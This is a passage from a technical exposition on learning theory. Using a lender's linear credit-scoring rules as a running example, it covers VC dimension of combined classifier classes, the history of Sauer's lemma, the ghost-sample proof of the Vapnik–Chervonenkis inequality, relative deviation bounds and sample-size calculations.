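### Classes built from other classes

An upper bound on the number of labelings a class produces can also be used to bound its VC dimension. If a class shatters v points, it produces 2ᵛ labelings of them, so an upper bound smaller than 2ᵛ on the number of labelings of v points shows that the class does not shatter them.

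Suppose the lender will pick either a linear rule on nine features (d = 10) or an interval of debt (d = 2). *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023) proves that merging two classes of VC dimension d₁ and d₂ gives a class of VC dimension at most d₁ + d₂ + 1, which is 13 here. Sauer's lemma gives a short proof. On n = d₁ + d₂ + 2 points, the first class produces at most as many labelings as there are subsets of size d₁ or less. The second produces at most as many as there are subsets of size d₂ or less, and taking complements shows that this equals the number of subsets of size d₁ + 2 or more. Neither count includes the subsets of size d₁ + 1, so the merged class produces fewer than 2ⁿ labelings.

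The extra 1 is necessary. On d₁ + d₂ + 1 points, the class of all classifiers that approve at most d₁ points and the class of all classifiers that reject at most d₂ points together produce every labeling.

Rules that use several classifiers at once cost more. Zhang and Wu (2022), in *Sauer's Lemma and Its Applications*, consider any fixed way of combining the outputs of k classifiers from a class of VC dimension d, such as a majority vote or an OR that approves if any of them approves. As with pairs in the last section, the counts multiply, so the combined class has at most Π_H(n)ᵏ labelings. If it shatters v points, with v ≥ d, then

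2ᵛ ≤ (ev/d)ᵈᵏ.

Taking logarithms and writing x for v/d turns the condition into x ≤ a ln x + a, with a = k/ln 2. The left side grows faster than the right, so x cannot be very large. Zhang and Wu prove more generally that if a > 0 and x ≤ a ln x + b, then x ≤ 2a ln(2a) + 2b. Since ln t ≤ t for t > 0, setting t = x/(2a) gives ln x ≤ ln(2a) + x/(2a). Substituting this gives x ≤ a ln(2a) + x/2 + b, and moving x/2 to the left and doubling finishes the proof. The same inequality will later give sample sizes from conditions where n appears both inside and outside a logarithm.

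The slightly sharper ln t ≤ t − 1 takes 2a off the result. With b = a this leaves x ≤ 2a ln(2a), and so

v ≤ 2dk · log₂(3k).

*VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* (2026) quotes the same constant from a 1989 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. A majority vote of three of the lender's linear classifiers thus has a VC dimension of at most 190. Zhang and Wu's final bound, 8kd · ln(8kd), gives 1,315 because they start from the cruder count n^(d+1) for each classifier.

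#### Disagreements between two classifiers

The lender may want to know how often two rules would treat the same applicant differently. The class of disagreements contains, for each pair of classifiers in H, the rule that outputs 1 where they differ. Here k = 2, and the coin-flip form of the bound gives

2ᵛ ≤ [ (v/d)ᵈ · (v/(v−d))ᵛ⁻ᵈ ]².

Solving numerically, v is at most about 9.09d. The simplified form would give 9.33d.

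For d = 10 this limits the VC dimension to 90. Sauer's exact sum lowers the limit to 82, and Cover's count lowers it to 76. A direct argument gives a much tighter limit. Two linear rules disagree on an applicant when one score is positive and the other is not. On a finite sample, shifting the cut-offs slightly makes every non-positive score negative without changing any decision, so the rules disagree exactly when the product of their scores is negative. Multiplying out that product gives one of the last section's curved rules with 55 weights, so the VC dimension is at most 55. The lemma gives a looser limit because it does not account for how the two classifiers interact.

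The method that gives the better VC dimension does not give the better count. For 20,000 points, the logarithm of the count is about 371 for the rules with 55 weights, but only 154 for the product of the two linear classifiers' counts. The gap is larger for the vote of three, where the product gives 231 and a VC dimension of 190 in the simplified form of the lemma gives about 1,075. To bound the count, it is better to multiply the individual counts and skip the VC dimension. The VC dimension of a combined class is mainly useful for theorems that require it as an input.

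#### Whether the extra logarithm is real

A combination of k linear classifiers has about dk adjustable weights, so a VC dimension proportional to dk looks plausible, and the factor log k looks like an artifact of the proof. *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa, 2018) reports that researchers generally expected this for ORs and ANDs of linear classifiers, and that several published papers assumed it.

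In low dimensions, the VC dimension of an OR of k linear classifiers grows only linearly in k. It is exactly 2k + 1 with two features and at most 4k with three. But Csikós and colleagues proved that with four or more features it grows like dk log k. Their proof starts from a known family of on the order of dk log k boxes. For any subset of these boxes, some set of at most k points hits every box in the subset and misses all the others. They then turn each box into a point, and each of the original points into a linear classifier that approves exactly the boxes it hit. An OR of k such classifiers can approve any subset of the boxes, so the class of these ORs shatters the whole family.

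The lender has nine features, so for ORs of many linear rules the logarithm is a real cost.

### Who proved it

Three groups arrived at the lemma within a few years, for unrelated reasons. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) had their results in draft by July 1966. Their 1968 announcement stated the lemma without proof for lack of space, and the journal received the full paper in May 1969. Their version is slightly weaker than the modern one. They use the smallest number of points that the class cannot shatter, d + 1, and prove that the count is below C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d+1). The extra term raises the lender's logarithm at 20,000 points from 84 to 91. Füredi and Pach call this version implicit, which seems unfair, since the 1971 paper states it as its first lemma and proves it in full. *On the Column Number of Delta-Modular Matrices* (2026) describes it more accurately as "a slightly weaker form".

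Norbert Sauer published the sharp sum in 1972. His paper gives no motivation beyond a question that Paul Erdős had passed on to him in Nice. *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma*, a web page on the history, points out that the dates conflict. The mention of Nice suggests the international congress of mathematicians held there in September 1970, but the journal had received the paper that February. When the page's author asked him, Sauer remembered that Erdős had raised the question on a visit to Calgary and that he himself had found a proof within a few weeks. The page suggests that Erdős may have read the 1968 announcement, which is possible, but nothing in Sauer's recollection confirms it.

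Saharon Shelah came to the lemma from model theory, a branch of mathematical logic. In *A Combinatorial Problem*, Shelah (1972) mentions the result in a few lines after a definition, says that "Perles and I prove" it, and adds that Sauer proved it "later and independently". Micha Perles did not publish a proof. Two mathematicians who searched Shelah's work for the lemma reported that they could not find it until Richard Dudley pointed to the definition. Many authors now call it the Sauer–Shelah or Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma.

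Keskin's *Sauer-Shelah Lemma* (2022) gives a new proof checked by the proof assistant Isabelle, and *VC-Dimension vs Degree* (2025) proves the bound using linear algebra. *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026) extends the bound to classifiers with more than two labels, such as one for a lender that also refers some applicants to a loan officer. With k labels, the i-th term of the sum gains a factor (k−1)ⁱ, and d becomes the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension, which equals the VC dimension when there are two labels. If that dimension were 10, a third label would raise the lender's logarithm from 84 to about 91.

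## From a count of labelings to a guarantee

Sauer's lemma limits the lender's linear classifiers to 2.8 × 10³⁶ labelings of 20,000 applicants. In their 1971 paper, Vapnik and Chervonenkis turned such counts into a guarantee about true rates. For every distribution P, every n and every ε > 0,

P(uniform deviation > ε) ≤ 4 · Π_H(2n) · exp(−nε²/8).

The growth function appears at 2n because the proof compares the lender's sample with a second sample of the same size.

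Two linear rules that label all 10,000 sampled applicants identically have the same empirical error rate, but their true error rates can differ because the rules can disagree about people outside the sample. Sorting classifiers by their labelings therefore leaves infinitely many true rates to control, so the proof starts by using the second sample to remove the true rates from the problem.

### Replacing the true rate with a ghost sample

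Imagine that the lender draws another 10,000 applicants independently from the same population. Nobody collects this ghost sample, which exists only in the proof. Let r(h) be a classifier's error rate on the real sample and r′(h) its error rate on the ghost sample. The claim is that

P(some h has |r(h) − err(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 · P(some h has |r(h) − r′(h)| > ε/2).

Suppose at least one classifier's empirical rate on the real sample differs from its true rate by more than ε, and let h\* be one such classifier. Lin and Abu-Mostafa (2008), in *Proof of the VC Inequality*, point out that the choice of h\* may depend on the real sample. It does not depend on the ghost sample, so the ghost sample works like a fresh test set for h\*. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that r′(h\*) differs from the true rate by more than ε/2 is at most 2 · exp(−nε²/2).

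If that number is at most 1/2, the ghost rate is within ε/2 of the true rate with probability at least 1/2. When it is within ε/2, r(h\*) and r′(h\*) are more than ε/2 apart. So the event on the right has at least half the probability of a bad real sample, which gives the factor 2.

For example, if ε = 0.2 and a rule errs on 50% of the population but only 20% of the lender's sample, its ghost rate will almost certainly fall between 40% and 60%, at least 20 points from its rate on the real sample.

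The condition 2 · exp(−nε²/2) ≤ 1/2 requires nε² to be at least 2.77. For smaller values, exp(−nε²/8) is above 0.7, so the right-hand side of the theorem is above 2.8 and the theorem holds trivially.

### Flipping a coin for each pair

We pair the first real applicant with the first ghost applicant, the second with the second, and so on. For each pair, we flip a fair coin and swap the two people if it lands heads. All 20,000 applicants are independent draws from P, so any pair was just as likely to arrive in the opposite order, and the swaps do not change the probability that some classifier has |r(h) − r′(h)| > ε/2.

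With the 20,000 pooled applicants and their pairing fixed, only the coins are random. If a given classifier errs on both members of a pair, or on neither, swapping them doesn't change its error count in either sample. If it errs on exactly one, the coin determines whether that error counts in the real sample or the ghost sample.

Let Dᵢ be the error (0 or 1) in the real position of pair i minus the error in the ghost position, after the swap. Each Dᵢ is −1, 0 or 1 and averages zero over the coin, the Dᵢ are independent, and r(h) − r′(h) is their average. Hoeffding's inequality, in the form used so far, needs variables between 0 and 1, so we apply it to (1 + Dᵢ)/2. This rescaling halves every deviation, and a gap of ε/2 becomes ε/4. With the pool fixed,

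P(|r(h) − r′(h)| > ε/2) ≤ 2 · exp(−2n(ε/4)²) = 2 · exp(−nε²/8).

Garivier (2018), in *Machine Learning 5*, writes the swaps as random plus and minus signs and gets the same exponent.

Such a gap is unlikely. Suppose a rule errs on exactly one member of 2,600 pairs, which is typical for an error rate of about 15%. After the swaps, its error counts in the two halves typically differ by about 51, the square root of 2,600. For the margin the lender will end up with, the gap has to exceed 1,300 errors.

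Other proofs shuffle the pool differently. Lin and Abu-Mostafa use all permutations of the 2n points and condition on the total number of errors in the pool. *A second look at the theory of generalization*, lecture notes from Georgia Tech, splits the pool into random halves and uses Hoeffding's result that his bound still holds for draws without replacement from a fixed list. Both proofs give the bound 2 · exp(−nε²/8). Swapping within pairs is easier to follow because the coin flips are independent, so the ordinary Hoeffding inequality is enough.

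In *A Refinement of Vapnik–Chervonenkis' Theorem*, Iosevich, Vagharshakyan and Wyman (2026) replace Hoeffding's inequality in the final step of the classical argument with a normal approximation whose error they bound explicitly. When ε√n is large, this shrinks the main term of the bound by a factor of order ε√n.

### From one labeling to all of them

On the fixed pool, H produces at most Π_H(2n) different error patterns. Two classifiers with the same pattern have the same r(h) and r′(h) however the coins land, so one representative per pattern is enough. The union bound over these representatives gives, with the pool fixed,

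P(some h has |r(h) − r′(h)| > ε/2) ≤ 2 · Π_H(2n) · exp(−nε²/8).

The right-hand side is the same for every pool, so it also bounds the average of the fixed-pool probability over pools drawn from P, which is the probability when the pool is random. Doubling this bound to account for the ghost-sample step gives the theorem.

*A second look at the theory of generalization* uses the worst possible pool at this step instead of averaging over pools. Averaging keeps more information because it lets us use the expected number of labelings of the pool rather than the maximum.

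The same bound holds for acceptance rates and for the rate of applicants who are approved and then default, because the classifiers in H produce no more distinct patterns of acceptances, or of approvals followed by default, than labelings. Guaranteeing all these types of rate at once requires splitting δ among them.

### The lender's margin

Setting the right-hand side of the theorem equal to δ and solving for ε gives

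ε = √( (8/n) · (ln Π_H(2n) + ln(4/δ)) ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Sauer's sum contributes 83.9 to the bracket and ln 80 contributes 4.4, so the margin is √(0.0008 × 88.3), or 0.266. The margin would be 0.255 with Cover's exact count and 0.269 with the simplified form (2en/d)ᵈ.

In the proof, a single error pattern produces a gap of ε/2 with probability at most 8.9 × 10⁻³⁹. Multiplying by the 2.8 × 10³⁶ patterns gives 0.025, and the ghost-sample step doubles this to 0.05.

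The margin for one classifier fixed in advance was 0.0136, about twenty times smaller. The constants in the proof reduce the exponent from 2nε² to nε²/8, a factor of 16, which makes the margin four times wider. Covering the whole class raises the logarithm from 3.7 to 88.3, which widens the margin by a further factor of 4.9.

A margin this wide is of little practical use. If the lender searches the class and finds a rule with a measured error of 14.9%, the theorem guarantees only that its true error is below about 41.5%. By comparison, approving everyone would have been wrong for 21% of the sampled applicants.

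The crude union bound over 32-bit weights gave 0.106, which is much tighter because that bound keeps Hoeffding's exponent of 2nε². It would remain tighter until each weight took up about 200 bits. The new bound, however, covers real-valued weights and does not depend on how a computer stores them. The next section gives better constants, which close part of the gap.

### Why the pool has to be fixed first

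A union bound needs a list of events that does not depend on the random outcome, but there is no list of Π_H(2n) classifiers until the pool is fixed. A different pool produces different patterns with different representatives, and over all possible pools the representatives may include every classifier in the infinite class. Hoeffding's inequality also requires a classifier fixed in advance, so it does not apply to a representative chosen after seeing the points, just as it did not apply to the lender's best of a thousand worthless rules.

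The ghost sample leaves some randomness even after we fix all 20,000 people, because the coin flips still decide who belongs to which half. The list of patterns depends only on the pool, and the coin flips are independent of the pool. If we fixed only the 10,000 real applicants, every empirical rate would be a fixed number and there would be no probability to bound.

*FLT_Proofs.Complexity.Generalization* documents part of a proof library in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. An early version of one lemma required a single set of representatives for all samples. The documentation calls that version "unprovable for infinite concept classes". In the corrected lemma, the representatives are chosen separately for each sample.

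### A shortcut that fails

It is tempting to skip the ghost sample. The class gives the n real points at most Π_H(n) labelings, so one might apply Hoeffding's inequality once per labeling and add up the results:

P(uniform deviation > ε) ≤ 2 · Π_H(n) · exp(−2nε²).

For the lender, the shortcut would give a margin of 0.064, about a quarter of the margin from the basic theorem.

Empirical acceptance rates are not always close to the true rates for every classifier in a class. Let the data be 100 points drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let H contain every classifier that approves at most 70 points and rejects the rest. Any fixed set of at most 70 points has probability zero, so every classifier in H has a true acceptance rate of 0. But for any sample, H contains the classifier that approves exactly the first 70 sampled points, and its empirical acceptance rate is 0.70. The uniform deviation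 is therefore 0.70 with probability 1.

The shortcut gives a false bound when ε = 0.69. The class produces every labeling of 100 points that approves at most 70 of them. That is nearly all 2¹⁰⁰ labelings, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. The exponential factor is exp(−95.22), or about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴². Doubling the product of these two numbers bounds the probability of a deviation above 0.69 by about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹, although such a deviation is certain.

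A larger sample does not help if the class grows with it. With 1,000 points and sets of at most 700, the deviation is still 0.70 every time, but the shortcut's bound falls to about 10⁻¹¹². The original example does not contradict the basic theorem, because the theorem's right-hand side there is more than 10⁵⁰, so it rules nothing out.

The mistake is in the choice of representatives. Hoeffding's inequality is correct for every set of 70 points chosen before the sample is drawn, since such a set almost surely contains none of the sample. But the set that causes the error is defined by the sample. Other sets in H give the sample the same labels, but the sum in the shortcut needs a fixed set to represent that labeling, and no fixed set works for all samples.

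The counterexample shows that the shortcut's argument cannot establish the 0.064 figure, so the lender would need another proof of it. The figure may still be large enough for the lender's classifiers, which are much less flexible than the sets in the counterexample.

The same slip is easy to make when some classifier in H is perfect. A fixed classifier with true error above ε has at most an exp(−nε) chance of making no mistake on the sample. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, the prose guide to the Lean library mentioned above, starts from this bound and then takes a union bound over the Π_H(n) behaviors on the sample.

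Reversing the counterexample shows that this step fails. Suppose the correct label is always 0, and let H contain the classifier that rejects everything and every classifier that approves all but at most 100 points. On 100 uniform points, the classifier that rejects only the sampled points makes no mistake on the sample and is wrong everywhere else. For ε = 0.99, the sum over behaviors is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, even though such a classifier exists for every sample. The example does not contradict the guide's final formula, which replaces Π_H(n) with the larger (en/d)ᵈ, but that formula needs a different proof. Proofs for group rates sometimes contain the same error.

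#### A valid count on n points

A valid proof can count labelings of n points instead of 2n. *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 5* (van Erven, 2026) does this and reaches Π_H(n). Changing one applicant changes the uniform deviation by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's for functions of this kind, keeps the deviation close to its average over all samples. The proof then has to bound that average.

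For each classifier, the coin-weighted difference between the real and ghost samples splits into one sum over each sample. The two sums have the same distribution, so the average deviation is at most twice the average of the largest coin-weighted error rate on the real sample. This last average is called the Rademacher complexity. With the sample fixed, only the coins are random, and the classifiers produce at most Π_H(n) error patterns. The largest coin-weighted error rate therefore averages at most √(2 · ln Π_H(n) / n) over the coins.

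With Cover's count, the lender's margin is then 0.252, against 0.255 from the basic theorem. So a valid argument using n points gives a weaker constant than the shortcut does. The choice of inequality in the last step also matters. Garivier's slides finish a similar argument with Markov's inequality, which they describe as a poor idea. The lender's margin would then be 2.9, which guarantees nothing because rates lie between 0 and 1.

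### What computers have checked

Keskin's Isabelle proof covers the counting half of the argument, Sauer's lemma. The probabilistic half is harder to formalize, partly because textbook proofs leave out a condition on the class H. The condition is needed because the event "some classifier in H has a large gap" is a union of one event per classifier. If H is uncountable, this union may have no well-defined probability, even when each separate event has one.

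The theorem can fail for this reason, as the following example shows. Suppose the continuum hypothesis holds, meaning that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Then the numbers between 0 and 1 can be ordered so that each has only countably many predecessors. Let each classifier approve one number and all its predecessors.

These classifiers act as thresholds in the strange order, so the VC dimension is 1 and Π_H(n) = n + 1. Each approves only countably many numbers, so its true acceptance rate on uniform data is 0. But in any sample, the classifier belonging to the point that comes last in the order approves every sampled point, so its acceptance rate on the sample is 1. The uniform deviation is therefore 1 at every sample size, even though the bound 4 · (2n + 1) · exp(−nε²/8) goes to zero as n grows.

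The proof breaks down at the ghost sample. When n = 1, the real point comes before any fixed ghost point with probability 0, but the ghost point comes after any fixed real point with probability 1. The event that the real point comes first would need probability both 0 and 1, so it has no probability.

*A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) removes the need for the continuum hypothesis. Using only the standard axioms of set theory, it constructs a class of VC dimension 1 and a learning rule that always fits its sample perfectly but is not PAC ("probably approximately correct"). A rule is PAC if, given a large enough sample, it has a small true error with high probability, whatever the distribution. So a finite VC dimension does not guarantee reliable learning without some regularity condition on the class.

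None of this affects the lender. Any labeling that a linear rule gives to 20,000 applicants can also come from a linear rule with rational weights and a rational cut-off, because the weights and cut-off can be changed slightly without altering any decision. There are only countably many such rules, and combining countably many events causes no difficulty.

Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, works out how little regularity the ghost-sample proof needs. The proof uses the probability that some classifier's error rate on the ghost sample exceeds its rate on the real sample by at least ε/2. Gupta proves that this probability is well defined if real parameters describe the classifiers and the label depends on the parameters and features in a measurable way. Practically any class a lender would use meets these conditions. The probability is still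 well defined when one rule decides which of two classifiers handles each case, as when a lender uses separate linear rules for the majority and the minority.

Gupta checked these results in Lean 4 as part of the library mentioned earlier. According to *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, the library contains 354 theorems in 21,728 lines and leaves no step unproved. Writing the proofs in Lean also showed that the library's definition of uniform convergence had its quantifiers in the wrong order. It let the required sample size depend on the distribution, so the proof that uniform convergence implies PAC learning failed. The corrected definition requires one sample size for all distributions.

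Gupta draws conclusions about PAC learning only for the case in which a classifier in H produces the true labels. The lender's data do not fit this case, since two applicants with the same nine numbers can have different outcomes. If the outcome were recorded as an extra feature that every classifier ignores, the true label would be a measurable function of the features. Gupta's result about the event would then apply, because it allows any measurable function to produce the true labels. But that function is not in H, so the conclusions about PAC learning would still not cover the lender.

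FormalSLT, a Lean 4 library by Robert Sneiderman (2026), seems closer to what the lender needs. It includes uniform-deviation bounds based on the VC dimension for ordinary error rates, and Sauer's lemma for finite families of sets. An earlier description of the library gave its scope as finite classes only.

Even if that limit still applied to the uniform-deviation bounds, it would matter little to the lender. Linear rules with 32-bit weights form a finite class, so measurability is not an issue, and their growth function is no larger than that of all linear rules. The basic theorem therefore gives them the same margin of 0.266.

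Other projects have formalized related results. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) lists a Lean proof by Tassarotti and colleagues that decision stumps (thresholds on one feature) are PAC learnable. It also lists a system by Bagnall and Stewart that uses the proof assistant Coq to prove error bounds for trained models.

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, formalized Dudley's entropy integral in Lean. The integral bounds the largest deviation over a class by grouping members that are close to one another, not only those that agree exactly on the sample. The project has about 30,000 lines of code and took roughly 500 hours of supervised work, with people planning the proofs and AI agents writing them. They report that the work exposed assumptions that standard textbooks leave implicit. Their library can support sharper bounds than the growth function gives, but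 it does not contain the growth-function theorem.

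## Choosing the form of the bound and computing a sample size

The basic theorem gives the lender a margin of 0.266 at 10,000 applicants. Much of that width comes from how the proof compares the real sample with the ghost sample, and a more careful comparison cuts the margin to less than a third of its size. The margin can be narrower still when the rates are near zero.

### Additive bounds and their constants

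An additive bound gives every classifier in the class the same margin, whatever its error rate. Anthony and Bartlett's textbook on neural network learning states the basic theorem in the form proved in the last section. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, use 8 · Π_H(n) · exp(−nε²/32) instead. Their proof splits the coin-weighted difference between the two samples into two sums, one for each sample. This halves the gap again, which divides the exponent by another factor of 4. The count is then over n points instead of 2n. For the lender, this lowers the logarithm of the count from 84 to 77, but the smaller exponent outweighs that and the margin rises to 0.512.

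Vapnik's later textbook gives a much tighter bound, 4 · Π_H(2n) · exp(−n(ε − 1/n)²). Two changes to the proof explain the gain. One of them replaces the basic proof's requirement that the ghost rate fall within ε/2 of the true rate, which guarantees a gap of only ε/2 between the two sample rates. When a classifier's rate on the real sample is more than ε above its true rate, it is enough that the ghost rate is not much above the true rate. The median of a binomial count is within 1 of its mean, so with probability at least 1/2 the ghost rate exceeds the true rate by at most 1/n. The two sample rates then differ by more than ε − 1/n, which multiplies the exponent by about 4.

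The other factor of 2 comes from shuffling the whole pool instead of swapping within pairs. A bound based on swapping has to cover a pool in which every pair contains exactly one error. If we pair the same people at random, only about half the pairs contain exactly one error, so the difference between the two halves has about half the variance.

Nothing forces the ghost sample to have n members, since nobody collects it. With kn members, the same argument gives, apart from corrections of order 1/n,

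4 · Π_H((k+1)n) · exp(−2nε² · k/(k+1)).

A larger ghost sample adds less noise, but it also increases the number of labelings of the pool. The lender gets the smallest margin, 0.076, at about k = 11, where the logarithm of the count is 102. At k = n − 1 the exponent is almost Hoeffding's 2nε², but the logarithm is 169 and the margin is back up to 0.093. *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds* combines enlarged "shadow samples" of this kind with the relative bounds described below.

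| Additive bound | Right-hand side | Margin, n = 10,000 | Margin, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devroye and colleagues | 8 · Π_H(n) · exp(−nε²/32) | 0.512 | 0.183 |
| Basic theorem | 4 · Π_H(2n) · exp(−nε²/8) | 0.266 | 0.094 |
| Vapnik | 4 · Π_H(2n) · exp(−n(ε − 1/n)²) | 0.094 | 0.033 |
| Ghost sample of 11n | 4 · Π_H(12n) · exp(−11nε²/6) | 0.076 | 0.027 |

The last two margins are narrower than the 0.106 that the lender got by counting 32-bit weights, but they are still wide. A rule found by searching the class, with a measured error of 14.9%, has a true error of at most 22.5%, while approving everyone was wrong for only 21% of the sample. With 100,000 applicants, the limit would be 17.6%, which beats approving everyone.

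Some published constants look better than these because their proofs are invalid. Iosevich and colleagues, whose normal approximation came up in the last section, state the Vapnik–Chervonenkis theorem as 2 · Π_H(n) · exp(−2nε²). They prove both that and their refinement by choosing representatives after seeing the sample, which the last section ruled out. The refined formula also has a term of about 0.47 · Π_H(n)/√n, which is more than 10²⁸ for the lender, so it would be useless here even with a valid proof.

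### Relative bounds, for rates near zero

Suppose the lender wants a cautious rule and tracks the share of all applicants who get approved and then default. This share is 6.3% for the existing rule. A search through the class finds a rule with a share of 1%, or 100 people out of 10,000. The best additive bound allows its true share to be as high as 8.6%.

An additive bound seems too pessimistic for low rates, because a frequency near 1% varies much less than one near 50%. For a single classifier fixed in advance, the standard deviation at n = 10,000 is 0.1 percentage points at a true rate of 1% and 0.5 points at 50%. Additive bounds assume the 50% case at every rate, whereas the margin in a relative bound shrinks with the square root of the rate.

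Anthony and Shawe-Taylor proved the standard version in 1993. In their bound, where p(h) is a classifier's true rate and r(h) is its empirical rate, the probability that some h has p(h) − r(h) > t√(p(h)/n) is at most 4 · Π_H(2n) · exp(−t²/4). *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) points out that the early proofs, including Anthony and Shawe-Taylor's, left the ghost-sample step incomplete and did not handle a zero denominator.

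Portier (2026), in *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes*, gives a new proof with smaller constants. For every t > 0 and every countable class,

P(some h has p(h) − r(h) > t√(p(h)/n)) ≤ (3/2) · Π_H(2n) · exp(−t²/4),

P(some h has r(h) − p(h) > t√(r(h)/n)) ≤ Π_H(2n) · exp(−t²/4).

As before, the lender can satisfy the countability condition by using only rational weights.

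To use the upper limit on the true rate, set the right-hand side of the first inequality to δ. This gives t² = 4 · ln(3Π_H(2n)/(2δ)), which is 349 for the lender, so every rule satisfies p ≤ r + 0.187√p. That is a quadratic in √p. For r = 1% it gives p ≤ 5.3%, an excess of 0.043. Portier also gives a simpler form that avoids the quadratic. With K = t²/n, which is 0.0349 here,

p − r ≤ √(Kr) + K.

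The excess is then 0.019 + 0.035 = 0.054. With 100,000 applicants, K falls to 0.0044, and the simple form allows an excess of 0.011, compared with 0.009 from the quadratic.

The improvement on Anthony and Shawe-Taylor is numerically small. Replacing 4 by 3/2 subtracts about 1 from a logarithm whose value is 88, and the excess in the simple form falls from 0.0541 to 0.0536. The inequality for r(h) − p(h) is a bigger improvement, because earlier versions needed an extra constant under the square root. It gives a lower limit on true rates, so a rule with a measured error of 14.9% has a true error of at least 7.7%. At 10,000 applicants, this limit is above zero only for measured rates above about 3.5%. Portier leaves open whether 3/2 and 1 are the best possible constants.

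The relative form gives a smaller margin than the best additive one in the table when the measured rate is below about 9%. At a measured rate of 14.9%, it allows an excess of 0.092, which is larger than the additive margin. The lender should therefore use the additive form for its overall error rate and the relative form for the rare event of approving someone who defaults.

Constants matter a lot at this sample size. *Density estimation for Hellinger via minimum-distance estimators* (Compton and Li, 2026) uses a relative bound on the gap between the square roots of the observed and expected counts. With an observed count of 100 in 10,000, the bound allows a true rate of 84%. The constants don't weaken the paper's results, which concern how fast an estimator improves with n, but the lender could not use this bound.

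#### How Portier's proof works

Older proofs lose a constant when they bring in the ghost sample, because they need the probability that a binomial count exceeds its mean. Portier avoids that probability. The steps for the r(h) − p(h) inequality are:

1. When r exceeds p, it also exceeds the average of r and p. So the bad event implies that, for some h, the quantity t√(n/2) · (r − p)/√(r + p) is above t²/2.
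2. By Markov's inequality applied to the exponential, the probability of this is at most exp(−t²/2) times the expected value of the largest exp(t√(n/2) · (r − p)/√(r + p)) over the class.
3. This exponential is a convex function of p, and p is the average of the ghost rate r′. By Jensen's inequality (a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function), putting r′ in place of p can only increase the expected value. No probability of 1/2 appears, so there is no factor of 2.
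4. Fix the pool and flip the coins as before. If a pattern has k errors in the pool, n(r − r′) is a sum of at most k random signs, and dividing by √(r + r′) scales it so that the expected exponential is at most exp(t²/4), whatever k is.
5. Adding up at most Π_H(2n) patterns and multiplying by exp(−t²/2) gives Π_H(2n) · exp(−t²/4).

In the other direction, the exponential is not convex for classifiers with an empirical rate of zero. Portier handles those separately, which adds a term that raises the factor from 1 to 3/2.

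### Classifiers with no errors on the sample

The separate argument is useful in its own right. For every ε > 0,

P(some h has r(h) = 0 and p(h) > ε) ≤ Π_H(2n) · 2^(−nε).

The exponent contains ε rather than ε², so the upper limit on the true error rate shrinks like 1/n. For the lender's 10,000 applicants, the limit is log₂(Π_H(2n)/δ)/n, or 0.0125. With 100,000 applicants it is 0.0016. At 10,000 applicants, the general relative bound would give 0.035, and the bound Blumer and colleagues published in 1989, 2 · Π_H(2n) · 2^(−nε/2), gives 0.025. A single classifier fixed in advance that makes no errors on 10,000 applicants has a true error rate of at most 0.0003.

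The proof weights each classifier that makes no errors on the real sample by 2 raised to its number of ghost errors. If a pattern has k errors in the pool, the real sample is error-free only when no pair contains two errors and every coin flip puts the pair's error in the ghost sample. This has probability at most 2^(−k), and the weight is then 2^k, so each pattern contributes at most 1 on average and all patterns together contribute at most Π_H(2n). Jensen's and Markov's inequalities then give the result.

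No linear rule will fit the lender's 10,000 repayment outcomes perfectly, so the bound does not apply to the overall error rate. It does apply to any other event that never occurs in the sample, such as approving someone who defaults. A rule could achieve that by rejecting nearly everyone, so the guarantee is little evidence that the rule is good.

### Solving for the sample size

The sample size n appears on both sides of these bounds because the growth function depends on it. Repeated substitution solves for n quickly. For a margin of 0.05, the basic theorem requires n ≥ 3,200 · (ln Π_H(2n) + ln 80). Starting with a guess of n = 100,000 on the right, successive substitutions give 356,000, 397,000 and 400,000, then settle at 401,000.

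We can get a closed formula from the inequality in the section on Sauer's lemma: if x ≤ a ln x + b, then x ≤ 2a ln(2a) + 2b. Replacing Π_H(2n) by (2en/d)ᵈ turns the condition on the sample size into n ≥ a ln n + b, with a = 8d/ε² and b = (8/ε²) · (d ln(2e/d) + ln(4/δ)). Any n larger than 2a ln(2a) + 2b therefore satisfies it. This formula gives 697,000, nearly twice what is needed, so it is more useful for showing that n grows like (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² than for planning data collection.

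The table lists how many applicants the lender's class needs for 95% confidence. The top row is for a single rule fixed in advance. In the row for zero errors, the margin is the limit on the true rate itself.

| Guarantee | 10 points | 5 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule, Hoeffding | 185 | 738 | 4,612 | 18,445 |
| Whole class, zero errors on the sample | 910 | 2,050 | 5,890 | 12,900 |
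| Whole class, relative, measured rate 1% | 3,360 | 8,190 | 29,400 | 87,200 |
| Whole class, additive, ghost sample of 11n | 5,470 | 25,200 | 185,000 | 820,000 |
| Whole class, additive, Vapnik | 8,710 | 41,000 | 306,000 | 1,380,000 |
| Whole class, basic theorem | 88,100 | 401,000 | 2,900,000 | 12,800,000 |

Halving an additive margin takes more than four times as much data. When a classifier makes no errors on the sample, halving the bound on its error rate takes a little over twice as much.

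### Removing the logarithm by chaining

All of these bounds contain ln Π_H(2n), which grows like d ln n, so the margin shrinks like √(d ln n / n). The ln n comes from the union bound, which adds the full failure probability of every pattern, even when two patterns differ on three applicants out of 10,000 and so have nearly identical errors.

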